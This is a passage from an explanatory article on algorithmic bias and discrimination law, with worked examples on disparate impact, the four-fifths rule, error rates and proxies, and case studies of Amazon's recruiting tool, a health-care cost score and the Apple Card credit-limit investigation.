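# Algorithmic bias: discrimination by gender and other sensitive attributes, and how it is detected

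## What counts as discrimination by an automated system

Algorithmic bias is a systematic skew in the results of an automated system, especially one that leaves some groups of people worse off than others. Employers, banks, courts, advertisers and welfare offices use automated systems to make, or help make, decisions about people. Researchers have studied the problem since at least the 1990s. It reached a wider public in 2016, when the news site ProPublica found racial differences in the errors of a risk score used by American courts (Abeba Birhane, Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). Computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers now work in the field, but they don't share a vocabulary. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology" in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, and much of the public argument about particular systems comes from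 people using the same word for different things.

### How a scoring system works

An insurance company, invented for this example, wants to hire claims handlers. It has records on 2,000 people it hired over the past ten years, including the details from each application (the inputs) and some information about how each person did in the job. The company wants to find good employees, but its records don't directly measure who is one, so somebody has to choose a measurable stand-in, called the target variable. Here it is whether the person stayed two years and earned a good rating from a supervisor.

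The choice of what to predict can itself put a group at a disadvantage. In *Algorithmic bias*, Fazelpour and Danks (2021) describe a university that wants to predict "student success", which could mean grades, later salary or the respect of fellow students. If minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, the university will predict less success for them using first-year grades than using second-year grades.

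Next, a learning algorithm, a procedure for finding patterns in data, searches the old records for the combination of inputs that best predicts the target variable. The result is a fitted model, a formula that the company can apply to people whose outcomes it does not yet know. Suppose the formula gives five points for each year of relevant experience, adds 0.6 times the applicant's mark on a skills test, and subtracts 12 points for a gap of more than six months in the CV. The algorithm set this deduction, without anyone at the company suggesting it, because people with such gaps in the old records tended to leave sooner.

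An applicant with five years' experience and a test mark of 70 gets 25 points for experience and 42 for the test, for a total of 67. A second applicant with the same experience and mark, who spent a year at home with a baby, gets 55. The company interviews everyone who scores above 60, so only the first applicant gets an interview. The company chose this threshold, which is not part of the prediction, probably by counting how many interviews it had time for.

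Real models may have hundreds of inputs, and many produce a probability instead of points. This probability is hard to check against one person's outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains that a score of 0.7 can be accurate if seven in ten of the people who receive it go on to do what the model predicted, whatever any one of them does.

### Three senses of "bias"

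Fazelpour and Danks define algorithmic bias, at its most neutral, as systematic deviation from some norm. Everything then depends on the norm.

Bias can mean statistical error or unequal results between groups. An insurer's model is biased in the first sense if it predicts that 80% of high scorers will stay and only 60% do, even if it is equally wrong about everyone. Results are biased in the second sense if, for example, a smaller share of women than of men gets an interview. Measuring such a difference is not enough to establish wrongful discrimination, which is a moral or legal judgement that a difference in treatment or results lacks an acceptable justification.

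A system can be biased in one of these senses and unbiased in another. Suppose supervisors at the insurer treated women so badly that many left within two years. The records would then correctly show that women leave sooner. A model that predicted departures very accurately would give women lower scores because of how the company had treated them, and better statistics would not fix that. Fazelpour and Danks note that context also matters, since the same code may be unbiased at one university and biased at another.

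Birhane's definition of bias covers performance that is "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate". This suits a survey of the field but leaves open what a particular accusation of bias means. Birhane also reports that some Black feminist scholars and scholars of science and technology argue that the word "bias" is so abstract that it makes racism or misogyny look like a technical accident for which nobody is responsible.

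### Which attributes the law protects

Every selection procedure is meant to treat people differently, and the law prohibits this only on certain grounds. A sensitive attribute is a personal characteristic that law or ethics restricts as a basis for unequal treatment. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and separate statutes cover age and disability. European Union law has a similar list that also includes sexual orientation.

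History explains these lists better than logic does. In 1964 American newspapers still printed separate help-wanted columns for men and women, and many employers openly turned away wives and mothers. Congress added sex to the employment part of the bill at a late stage, through an amendment by Howard Smith, a Virginia congressman who opposed the bill as a whole. Martha Griffiths of Michigan and other women in the House argued for it, and it passed. The moral case is simpler. People do not choose their sex, it says very little about whether a given person can handle insurance claims, and employers had used it for generations to keep half the population out of well-paid work. (The statutes use the word "sex" where the fairness literature mostly uses "gender"; both usually compare only women with men.)

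A model can sort people by a sensitive attribute even if that attribute is not among its inputs. In *The use of algorithms for recruitment and selection* (2022), the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights warned employers that a record of work experience can reveal an applicant's age, or her sex if it shows maternity leave. An input that is permitted in itself but gives information about a sensitive attribute is called a proxy.

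### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law has two concepts of discrimination. The first, disparate treatment, means treating a person differently because of a sensitive attribute. If the insurer added a field for sex to its formula and took five points off every woman, that would be disparate treatment, even if women in the old records had left sooner on average. The nearest European concept is direct discrimination, though American courts look for a discriminatory motive and European courts do not require one.

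Disparate impact occurs when an employer applies a seemingly neutral rule to everyone, the rule harms one group more than another, and the employer cannot adequately justify it. The close equivalent in European law is indirect discrimination. *Recruiter of computer?* (2021), by the Dutch human rights institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens), gives the example of an algorithm that rejects everyone with a gap in their CV, which lowers women's chances of getting a job because they more often interrupt work when they have children.

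A criterion that puts a protected group at a disadvantage may still be lawful if it is justified. The institute notes that rejecting applicants who do not speak Dutch disadvantages people of foreign origin, but an employer may do so if the job involves many Dutch-speaking customers. Direct discrimination can almost never be justified. An employer who wants to justify a criterion has to be able to explain it, which can be a problem for users of complicated models. In the institute's view, an employer who cannot explain why a model rejected people fails the legal standard for a hiring procedure and cannot pass the blame to the software's supplier.

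The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and other agencies adopted the same structure in the 1978 *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. Under the guidelines, a selection procedure with an adverse impact on a race, sex or ethnic group counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, usually with evidence that it predicts or reflects job performance. If two procedures serve the employer about equally well, the employer should use the one with the smaller adverse impact. The insurer would therefore have to check whether its model predicts nearly as well without the CV gap.

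### The four-fifths rule

The guidelines contain a rule of thumb for how large a difference must be to count as an adverse impact. A group's selection rate is the share of the group that receives the favourable decision, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. The agencies will generally regard a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of adverse impact.

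Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the insurer, and it interviews 300 of the men and 210 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, and

impact ratio = 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70

which is below 0.80. To reach the line the insurer would have had to interview 240 women.

The four-fifths rule is a screening device for agencies that cannot investigate everyone, and it can mislead when the number of applicants is very small or very large. If 20 men and 14 women apply and the company interviews six men and three women, the ratio of selection rates is 0.71, but interviewing one more woman would raise it to 0.95. With 10,000 applicants of each sex and selection rates of 30% for men and 26% for women, the ratio is 0.87, which passes, yet 400 fewer women than men are selected, a gap that chance would almost never produce. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can therefore still count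 as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer has discouraged a group from applying. A larger difference may be excused if, for instance, a special recruiting drive has brought in an unusual pool of applicants.

Software developers have often dropped these qualifications. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) traced how computer scientists turned the rule into a formula, named it "disparate impact", and built it into popular fairness toolkits. They point out that in court a ratio below 0.80 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact, and that judges give more weight to tests of statistical significance. The ratio also depends on which outcome is counted. The insurer rejects 70% of men and 79% of women, a ratio of 0.89, which suggests a much smaller gap than the 0.70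 ratio of acceptance rates, although both describe the same decisions.

Passing the test therefore does not show that a company treats women fairly, though failing it does call for an explanation. The rule's official standing is also now in doubt. According to the National Law Review, the Justice Department declared the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines unconstitutional in June 2026, and the EEOC plans to rescind its part of the Uniform Guidelines.

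### Why the gap does not settle the matter

Suppose that the insurer interviews only applicants with an adjuster's licence, which 500 of the 1,000 men and 350 of the 1,000 women hold. It interviews 60% of the licence holders of each sex, or 300 men and 210 women. These are the same figures that failed the four-fifths rule, and the whole gap comes from the licence. If the law requires the licence for the job, the company has a good defence. If the company requires it only out of habit, the requirement is itself a neutral-looking practice that harms women more, and the figures support a claim against the company.

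Much of the argument in real cases is about whom to compare. Watkins and colleagues imagine a dispute over women firefighters in Brooklyn, where one side might use the population of the borough for comparison and the other the population of all New York. In a 1989 passage quoted in the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact in AI Accountability Sources*, the US Supreme Court held that the comparison should generally be between the people in the job and the qualified people in the labour market. This standard is less helpful when the two sides disagree about what qualifies someone.

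Equal selection rates don't prove that a system is free of discrimination, just as unequal rates don't prove that it discriminates. Suppose women do better than men on the skills test, and the company deducts five points from every woman to make the selection rates equal. The impact ratio is 1.00, but each woman the deduction puts below the threshold has lost an interview because of her sex. Equal overall rates can also hide a step that screens out one group more than another. Under the guidelines, agencies usually need not examine individual steps when the overall rates are even, except for requirements, such as a minimum height or weight, that courts have already found irrelevant to similar jobs.

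Carelessness can produce equality as well. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, describe a company that selects with care in one group and carelessly in another, at the same rate. Let the insurer choose 300 of 1,000 men by a good model, and 300 of 1,000 women by drawing lots. Suppose also that 400 people in each group would do well in the job. Sorting everyone by what the company decided and how the person would have turned out gives four cells:

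| | Selected | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Would do well** | True positives: 270 men, 120 women | False negatives: 130 men, 280 women |
| **Would not do well** | False positives: 30 men, 180 women | True negatives: 570 men, 420 women |

The selection rate is 30% for both sexes. Both also have the same base rate, 40%, which is the share of a group that has the outcome being predicted, here doing well in the job. The error rates differ. The false negative rate, the share of people with the outcome whom the system fails to flag, is 32.5% for men (130 of 400) and 70% for women (280 of 400). The false positive rate, the share of people without the outcome whom the system flags, is 5% for men (30 of 600) and 30% for women (180 of 600). A capable woman is more than twice as likely as a capable man to be rejected, and the women selected will perform worse on average than the men selected, which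 may reinforce prejudice against women.

*Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) divides false positives by the number of people who truly lack the outcome to get the false positive rate, and false negatives by the number who truly have it to get the false negative rate. Dividing false positives by everyone selected instead gives the false discovery rate, which for women in this example is 180 of 300, or 60%. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry gives this as the definition of the false positive rate. Which error harms the person being judged depends on how the system is used. In hiring it is usually a false negative, while in a court that uses a score to predict crime it is a false positive. The dispute over which of these rates should be equal began with one such court score, COMPAS.

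An employer can seldom fill in the whole table, because it sees how the people it hired turned out but not how those it rejected would have done. Fazelpour and Danks call this the selective labels problem. As a result, the employer can't calculate the false negative rate, which matters most to a rejected applicant, from its own records. Even the outcomes it does see may be wrong. If supervisors underrate women, some women who did well will be recorded as poor performers, and the error rates will reflect the supervisors' misjudgment.

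## Amazon's recruiting tool and how a model learns to discriminate

In 2014 Amazon began building software to read job applications and pick out the people worth hiring. The company had abandoned the project by early 2017. Almost everything the public knows about it comes from one Reuters story published in October 2018, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relied on five anonymous sources familiar with the work.

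The team worked at Amazon's engineering centre in Edinburgh and grew to about a dozen people. They wanted a program to search the web for promising candidates and rate them from one to five stars, much as shoppers rate products on Amazon. One source described the ideal as an engine that would take in 100 résumés and return the best five, whom Amazon would then hire.

The team built 500 models, each for a particular kind of job and location, and trained them on résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men. The models covered some 50,000 terms from past résumés. They gave little weight to skills common among IT applicants, such as writing various kinds of code, which is reasonable because common skills do little to distinguish applicants. They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

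By 2015 Amazon had realised that the system did not treat men and women alike when it rated candidates for software and other technical jobs. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and it marked down graduates of two women's colleges, which Dastin's sources did not name. The engineers edited the models to make them neutral to these terms, but the sources said the models could still sort candidates in some other discriminatory way.

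Faults in the data also led the models to often recommend unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and the results were almost random. Executives lost hope and disbanded the team. According to one source, Amazon kept a much reduced version for chores such as removing duplicate candidate profiles. Another said that a new team in Edinburgh was trying again, with a focus on diversity.

Amazon told Reuters that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied on them alone, and Amazon did not dispute that recruiters had looked at them. Both statements can be true if looking at a ranking does not count as evaluating the people in it, but a low ranking could still have hurt a woman's chances.

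### What nobody outside Amazon knows

No outsider examined the models, the résumés or the scores. Amazon has not published the size of the penalties, so the word "women's" may have lowered an applicant's rating by a tenth of a star or by three stars. Outsiders also cannot calculate selection rates for men and women, or say whether any woman missed a job because of the tool.

It is also unclear what the models were supposed to predict. Dastin attributes the bias to most of the old résumés coming from men, but this cannot be the whole explanation. Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply to a company, and it hires one in ten of each. The word "women's" is on 20 of the women's résumés, and the company hires two of these 20. People with the word on their résumés then have the same 10% success rate as everybody else, so penalising the word would not help an algorithm trained to predict hiring, even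 though nine in ten applicants are men.

Amazon may have hired women less often than men with similar résumés, and the models may have learned this pattern. Or the models may have favoured candidates who resembled Amazon's existing engineers. In that case, a word that was rare among those engineers would count against a candidate even if the recruiters had been fair. Rachel Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, leans towards the second explanation in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*. Goodman had not seen the model, but argues that a tool that selects résumés similar to past ones is almost bound to reproduce the existing workforce, and that the two colleges were "presumably not attended by many existing Amazon engineers". Chance may also have played a part, since a model with 50,000 terms will penalise some of them without good reason, but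 it is less likely to explain why the word and both colleges were all penalised.

If the models copied Amazon's hiring decisions, they are evidence that its recruiters had favoured men, but if they only measured resemblance, they are evidence of a badly designed tool.

### The target variable and its labels

Barocas and Selbst (2014) described how such a model could come about before Amazon's tool was publicly known. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, which the California Law Review published in 2016, they went through the steps of building a model and showed how discrimination can enter at each of them, usually without anyone intending it. They also argued that American employment law is poorly equipped to deal with the result. According to Kusner and Loftus (2020), in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, machine-learning researchers launched the subfield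 of algorithmic fairness partly in response to the article.

The employer first chooses a target variable, and that choice can itself put a group at a disadvantage, as with the university's measures of student success. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the EEOC that an employer has to consider such effects at the outset to avoid them. The employer also has to choose the class labels, which are the categories used to sort past cases. It might label everyone who stayed two years "good" and everyone else "not good", though reasonable people could draw that line differently.

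Amazon's models rated candidates on a five-star scale, but Dastin's sources did not explain how Amazon had defined a good candidate for the models.

### A health score that predicted cost

The best evidence of how much harm the choice of target variable can cause comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so many health systems use a commercial score to decide who needs one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used score. The Becker's Hospital Review article *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients*, citing the Wall Street Journal, identified it as a product of the company Optum.

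The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and records of what later happened to the patients, which outsiders seldom get. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether they would benefit.

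Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and white patients who had the same score. If the score measured need equally well for both groups, they should have been about equally ill. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients therefore had to be sicker, on average, than white patients to get the same score.

The cause was the target variable. The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. They generally do, and the Black patients in the study cost more on average than the white patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they were more often ill. But they had an average of 1.90 active chronic illnesses against 1.20, so spending per illness was roughly $4,400 for Black patients and $6,300 for white patients. (This is a crude comparison, since some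 illnesses cost far more than others.) *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, a later paper on the same problem, explains that because access to care is unequal, white people are more likely to seek treatment, and so have higher bills than equally sick members of racial minorities.

An ordinary accuracy check would have missed all this. The algorithm was built to predict cost, and *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes in discussing the case that its predictions were equally good for Black and white patients.

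To estimate how many places were affected, the researchers ran a simulation, which the health-care research foundation NIHCM has summarised. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers then tried other target variables. Working with the manufacturer, they predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84% without new data about race or a more sophisticated algorithm.

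*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the study covers one algorithm at one medical centre, and that the results may not hold elsewhere. The exact figures would probably differ, but the mechanism very likely applies elsewhere, because Obermeyer and colleagues describe the algorithm as typical of a kind of tool that, by industry estimates, health systems apply to about 200 million Americans a year.

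### Biased labels and unrepresentative data

A company can choose a sensible target variable but have inaccurate records of it, for example because supervisors underrate women. A learning algorithm treats the labels in its training data as correct and cannot detect the supervisors' errors.

The classic example, older than the term "big data", is a program that St George's Hospital in London built to copy its staff's assessments of applicants to its medical school. James Grimmelmann, who reviewed the Barocas and Selbst article for Jotwell, writes that the program agreed with the staff 90% to 95% of the time. The staff's decisions had been racist and sexist, and the program repeated their bias, "merely reflecting that already in the system", in the phrase Grimmelmann quotes.

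That 90% to 95% was an excellent result by the usual measure. Developers normally test a model by holding back some of the old records and checking whether it predicts them correctly. If the same biased people produced all the records, a model that copies their bias will pass, and one that judged women fairly would score worse because its predictions would match the records less often. According to Barocas in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, the records lack the objective assessment that each person should have received. Correcting the labels would mean estimating that assessment, and even that would not help the women whom the insurer's supervisors drove out, since the records of their leaving were accurate.

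In their July 2015 testimony, Barocas and Selbst gave the example of an employer that had consistently rejected applicants from women's colleges, so a computer trained on its decisions learned to do the same. Amazon found its own problem that year, and the public did not hear of it until more than three years after the testimony. The example closely resembles Amazon's case, but the Amazon evidence only suggests that the labels were biased. The labels would have been biased if Amazon had trained the models on its own hiring decisions and those decisions had favoured men, and neither point is established.

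Accurate labels don't help much if the records include too few people from some groups. An employer that has seldom hired older workers, or never recruited in certain neighbourhoods, has few examples from which an algorithm could learn to recognise good employees from these groups. This matters most when the traits that predict success differ between groups. Suppose the insurer's records contain 950 good claims handlers under 50, most of whom have a business degree, and 50 good ones over 50, most of whom have no degree but long experience in a repair shop. An algorithm that rewards the degree and ignores repair-shop experience will be right about most of the good employees in the records. It will also turn away most of the capable older applicants, but this will barely reduce its overall accuracy.

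The Amazon evidence is better on this point, since Dastin reports that most of the résumés came from men. The effect of that imbalance is less clear. As the example of the 900 men and 100 women shows, a shortage of women does not by itself produce a penalty for the word "women's". But it leaves a model with little information about which terms distinguish a good female engineer from a mediocre one, especially when there are 50,000 terms to learn about from a small number of résumés.

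### The choice of features

Features are the inputs a developer lets the model use. No employer can record everything that makes people good at their jobs, and the details it records may describe some groups better than others.

Barocas and Selbst use the example of an applicant's university. Employers give its reputation enormous weight, although it may reveal very little about skills. Members of some protected groups are less likely to have attended famous universities, so an employer that relies on reputation will overlook more of the capable people in those groups. This happens even though nobody has rated them unfairly, because applicants' files lack the information needed to tell the capable from the less capable. Barocas calls this "unintentional redlining", after the American practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods regardless of the individual borrower.

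More detailed information can help employers assess applicants more accurately. Barocas and Selbst mention companies that found skilled workers in overlooked groups by searching public data for evidence of what they could do. But a good test of skill costs money and looking at the name of an applicant's university is free, so an employer may decide that assessing some groups less accurately is cheaper than fixing the problem.

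Adding features can also do harm if the target variable is a poor measure of what the model is meant to predict. People who live far from a hospital may use it less and so cost less, without being any healthier. Adding each patient's distance from the hospital to the health-care algorithm's inputs could then improve its predictions of cost but make it worse at identifying sick people.

The features in Amazon's tool were terms from résumés, which are a poor guide to how well somebody writes software. The tool recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, which suggests that its features, or its data generally, were too coarse. Dastin did not report whether the models made more mistakes about women than about men.

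### Proxies, or why deleting the sex column does not work

Removing sex from the data, an approach researchers call "fairness through unawareness", usually fails to prevent sex discrimination because proxies for sex remain.

Suppose 500 women and 500 men, equally qualified, once applied to the insurer. Its managers hired 20% of the women and 40% of the men. They ignored gaps in CVs, so within each sex, applicants with a gap were hired at the same rate as those without one. But 40% of the women had a gap, compared with 10% of the men.

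| | Women hired | Men hired | All applicants hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gap in CV** | 40 of 200 (20%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 60 of 250 (24%) |
| **No gap in CV** | 60 of 300 (20%) | 180 of 450 (40%) | 240 of 750 (32%) |

The insurer now deletes the sex column and trains a model to predict who gets hired. The model can use only the right-hand column of the table, so it gives people with a gap a score of 24% and people without one a score of 32%. A gap lowers the score by eight percentage points because it has become a stand-in for being a woman, although the gap itself never affected anyone's chances.

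If the insurer interviews everyone who scores above 30%, it will interview the 300 women and 450 men without a gap, which is 60% of the women and 90% of the men. The impact ratio is 0.67, below the four-fifths threshold. The model also penalises the 50 men with gaps, whom the managers had treated like other men.

If the insurer had kept the sex column, the algorithm would have attributed the whole difference to sex and none of it to gaps. A model that openly took 20 points off every woman would be unlawful, but the insurer could at least see the problem. Deleting the column removes only part of that penalty and hides its cause.

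The more inputs a model has, the more accurately it can infer a person's sex. If each clue appears on 70% of women's CVs and 30% of men's, and the clues are independent of one another within each sex, guessing from one clue is right 70% of the time. Following the majority of three clues raises this to 78%, of 11 clues to 92%, and of 25 clues to 98%. Barocas and Selbst call this redundant encoding, because the data still contain the sensitive attribute several times over after someone has deleted it.

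Real clues are rarely independent, however, so the danger may be smaller in practice than the arithmetic suggests. In *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023) predicted race using the medical records of more than five million American patients who had reported their own race. Adding over 1,000 features, including diagnoses, allergies and insurance plans, contributed very little beyond names and addresses. Even with all of these included, the predictions contained substantial errors.

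This counters the claim that big data always reveals everything, but it offers limited comfort to a job applicant. A résumé has a name and address at the top, and a first name alone usually reveals a person's sex. Other data have also revealed more than expected. Cheng and colleagues cite work in which computers predicted patients' race from X-ray images with high accuracy, and a study of Boston mortgage applications in which ordinary credit information predicted race better than ZIP codes did.

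Removing every proxy is impractical because many are useful for legitimate reasons. Barocas and Selbst describe Evolv, a company that helped employers predict which workers would soon leave and found that the distance between home and work was among the best predictors. Evolv decided not to use it because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, so distance could be a proxy for race. Other companies did use it. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious way to determine how closely an input must correlate with a protected group before it becomes worrying, or how relevant it must be to be acceptable despite the correlation.

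Prince and Schwarcz (2023) offer a partial test. They define proxy discrimination as the use of a neutral-looking practice that is useful to the person applying it at least partly because it harms a protected group. This can happen unintentionally if group membership itself predicts what the firm cares about. Long commutes are tiring, so distance would help predict who leaves even if every neighbourhood were perfectly mixed. The CV gap in the table helps only because it identifies women, so using it counts as proxy discrimination under this definition.

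The Amazon evidence shows this mechanism more clearly than any other. Having been captain of a women's chess club does not suggest that someone is a bad programmer, and it is hard to see what a penalty for the word "women's" could have reflected other than sex. "Executed" and "captured" are harder to classify. They were more common on men's résumés, but they might also have carried information about how applicants described their work. The engineers could make the models ignore words containing "women", but they had no similarly easy way to find all the ordinary verbs that men use more often.

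### Deliberate discrimination behind a model

Masking is the use of a model to hide intentional discrimination. An employer who doesn't want to hire mothers could search the data for an innocent-looking input that identifies them, and then claim to be following the model. Grimmelmann adds a version that would be even harder to trace, in which a data broker deliberately excludes certain neighbourhoods from a database of tenants, and an employer later buys a screening tool built on that database without knowing about the exclusion.

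Barocas and Selbst consider masking possible but less urgent than the other problems, because intentional discrimination is already so hard to prove that an employer has little reason to pay for an elaborate disguise. This argument is weaker now that models are much cheaper than they were in 2015. Nothing in the Amazon evidence points to masking, and by every account the company discovered the bias itself and tried to remove it.

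### Are human recruiters any better?

If Amazon's models learned their preferences from the company's recruiters, those recruiters were already biased. A critic of algorithms has to compare them with the people who would otherwise make the decisions, and those people fare badly in the comparison. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that because human discrimination is so hard to detect, algorithms could make anti-discrimination law easier to enforce.

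A recruiter accused in court of favouring men may lie about why he rejected an applicant, or may sincerely give the wrong reason. Kleinberg and colleagues cite decades of psychology research showing that people are poor judges of their own motives. In one set of experiments, people were less likely to help a stranger when others were present, but afterwards they persistently denied that the others had made any difference.

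An investigator can test a model by running it, even though reading its code won't reveal everything it does. She can submit a résumé, delete the word "women's", submit it again and compare the scores. She can also find out which data the developers used and what they told the algorithm to predict, then work out how much each choice contributes to a gap between men and women. She can't do any of this with a recruiter's mind. The Amazon case supports the argument that models are easier to examine than recruiters, and does so better than critics usually admit, because the engineers identified particular words and colleges that lowered the scores.

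Kleinberg and colleagues also think that a well-designed algorithm can correct for human bias. Suppose teachers write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race than those students deserve. An algorithm that uses data on race can learn that these students get better college grades than their letters suggest, and raise its predictions for them. Without that data, it will treat their letters the same as everyone else's.

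This works because the teachers did not produce the college grades. If the professors are prejudiced too, the algorithm has nothing to check the letters against. Testing a model by changing a word on a résumé has the same limit, because it shows how the model treats the word but not whether the supervisors' ratings in the training data were fair. Barocas and Selbst made this point about the law, arguing that without unbiased data for comparison, it may be impossible to show how biased a model is or that a better one was available.

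The other difficulty is getting access to the models and their training data. Kleinberg and colleagues say their claim depends on rules requiring companies to keep the training data and every component of the algorithm, and to make them available for examination. Without these rules, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. Amazon's engineers could test their models, but nobody outside the company could, and the public learned of the problem three years late because a few people talked to a reporter. Unlike Amazon, many employers buy their software from a supplier and cannot examine or change it themselves.

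Even with full access, finding a bias is easier than removing it. Amazon's team knew which terms were at fault and edited them out, but still could not be sure that the models were fair. A single model can also do more damage than a single recruiter, because recruiters have different prejudices and an applicant rejected by one may be accepted by another. Applicants lose that chance when a company screens everyone with the same model.

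The two sides' views overlap. Barocas and Selbst told the EEOC that they wanted employers to use data carefully, not to stop using it, and Kleinberg and colleagues call it naive, even dangerous, to treat "algorithmic" as another word for "objective". They differ mainly over how likely it is that anyone will be able to inspect the algorithms. In 2018, Goodman and other critics told Dastin that suing an employer over automated hiring could be extremely difficult, because candidates might never find out that the employer had used it.

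## The Apple Card complaints and the problem of secret scores

Married couples can compare their credit limits, while rejected job applicants rarely learn how a program rated the other candidates. In November 2019 David Heinemeier Hansson, a software entrepreneur, complained on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had offered him a limit 20 times his wife's. They filed joint tax returns and lived in a community property state, where most of what either spouse earns belongs to both. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that he had received 10 times his wife's limit. "We have no separate bank or credit card accounts or any separate assets," he wrote, in a tweet quoted in PaymentsJournal's *Holy Algorithm Apple Card Shines with NY Banking Examiner*.

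Apple advertised the card as "created by Apple, not a bank", but Goldman Sachs decided who got one and on what terms. According to AppleInsider's *Goldman Sachs cleared of Apple Card discrimination claims*, the bank insisted that the differences reflected creditworthiness and said it did not know applicants' sex or marital status when it made decisions. Hansson also objected to the secrecy. A customer service agent could not explain the two limits, and new cardholders could not get an increase for six months.

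Within days, Goldman Sachs looked at both couples' files again, raised the wives' limits to match their husbands', and dropped the six-month wait. This suggests that the bank could have lent the two women far more from the start. It doesn't prove that the first limits were discriminatory, since a bank in the middle of a scandal has other reasons to raise them.

### The New York investigation

The New York State Department of Financial Services, which supervises Goldman Sachs's bank and enforces state and federal laws against discrimination in lending, opened an investigation that November. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation*, published on March 23, 2021, found no unlawful discrimination against women.

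Investigators read several thousand pages of records from Apple and Goldman Sachs and interviewed people who had complained. They looked first for disparate treatment, such as a policy of giving women lower limits, and found none. To test for disparate impact, they ran a regression on the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the card's launch in August 2019 until the first complaints. A regression estimates how much an outcome varies with one factor, such as sex, when other factors are held equal. They concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes.

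The Department also asked the bank to explain its decision on every person who had complained to the Department. Each time, the bank could name the factors responsible, such as the applicant's credit score, income, debts or missed payments, and none was unlawful.

The report's criticism concerned how the companies treated their customers. Federal law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, but not when they grant a low limit, so the bank had told these cardholders very little. The Department thought the bank had rushed to meet a launch date and was unprepared for customers surprised by its decisions. Apple and Goldman Sachs later published an explanation of how they set credit terms. They also started a programme that gives some rejected applicants step-by-step instructions for qualifying, and more than 70,000 people had enrolled by the time of the report.

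The investigation is good evidence that Goldman Sachs had no rule against women, because the investigators had access to the bank's records and a very large sample. Outsiders can't check the statistical analysis, because the Department published no regression results, did not list the characteristics it held equal, and did not say how it knew which applicants were women. It also did not publish the simplest figures, the average credit limits and approval rates for each sex.

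### How spouses who share everything get different limits

Sharing finances does not entitle a couple to the same credit terms, because American credit records belong to individuals. Many of the people who complained believed that it did. The New York State Department of Financial Services found that the spouses in these couples typically had different credit scores. In some couples, only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several cards and a line of credit while the other had a single card.

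Many couples also share a card by making one spouse an authorised user, who can spend on the account but is generally not liable for the debt. Lenders may give this less weight than an account in the user's own name. The Apple Card didn't allow authorised users at the time, so both spouses had to apply, and the bank assessed them separately.

An invented couple, Anna and Ben, pay all their bills from a joint account. Ben has the mortgage and four credit cards in his name, while Anna has one card. A lender sets each applicant's limit at $1,000 plus $3,000 for every account in their own name with two years of punctual payments, so Ben gets $16,000 and Anna gets $4,000. The lender doesn't know their sex, and the limits would be reversed if Anna held Ben's accounts and he held hers.

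A lender can defend this formula, since people who have managed several debts well will probably manage another. But Anna is a safer customer than her record suggests, because both sets of payments depend on the same household income and habits. Under American rules, a woman can ask a lender to consider an account in her husband's name if she can show that it reflects her own creditworthiness. To use this rule, she has to know that her thin record was the problem, and Goldman Sachs's customer service could not tell people that.

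Past lending practices also help explain why husbands and wives have these records. Before Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974, lenders commonly refused to give women credit without a male co-signer, and some reduced their estimate of a woman's future income because she might have children. Statistical scoring was partly an attempt to replace such judgments. The Act prohibited lenders from relying on sex or marital status, and Congress later added race, age and other attributes.

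### What leaving out sex can guarantee

Goldman Sachs's defence was fairness through unawareness, the rule the insurer followed when it deleted its sex column. Under this rule, applicants who differ only by sex get the same result, but women and men may still get different results on average.

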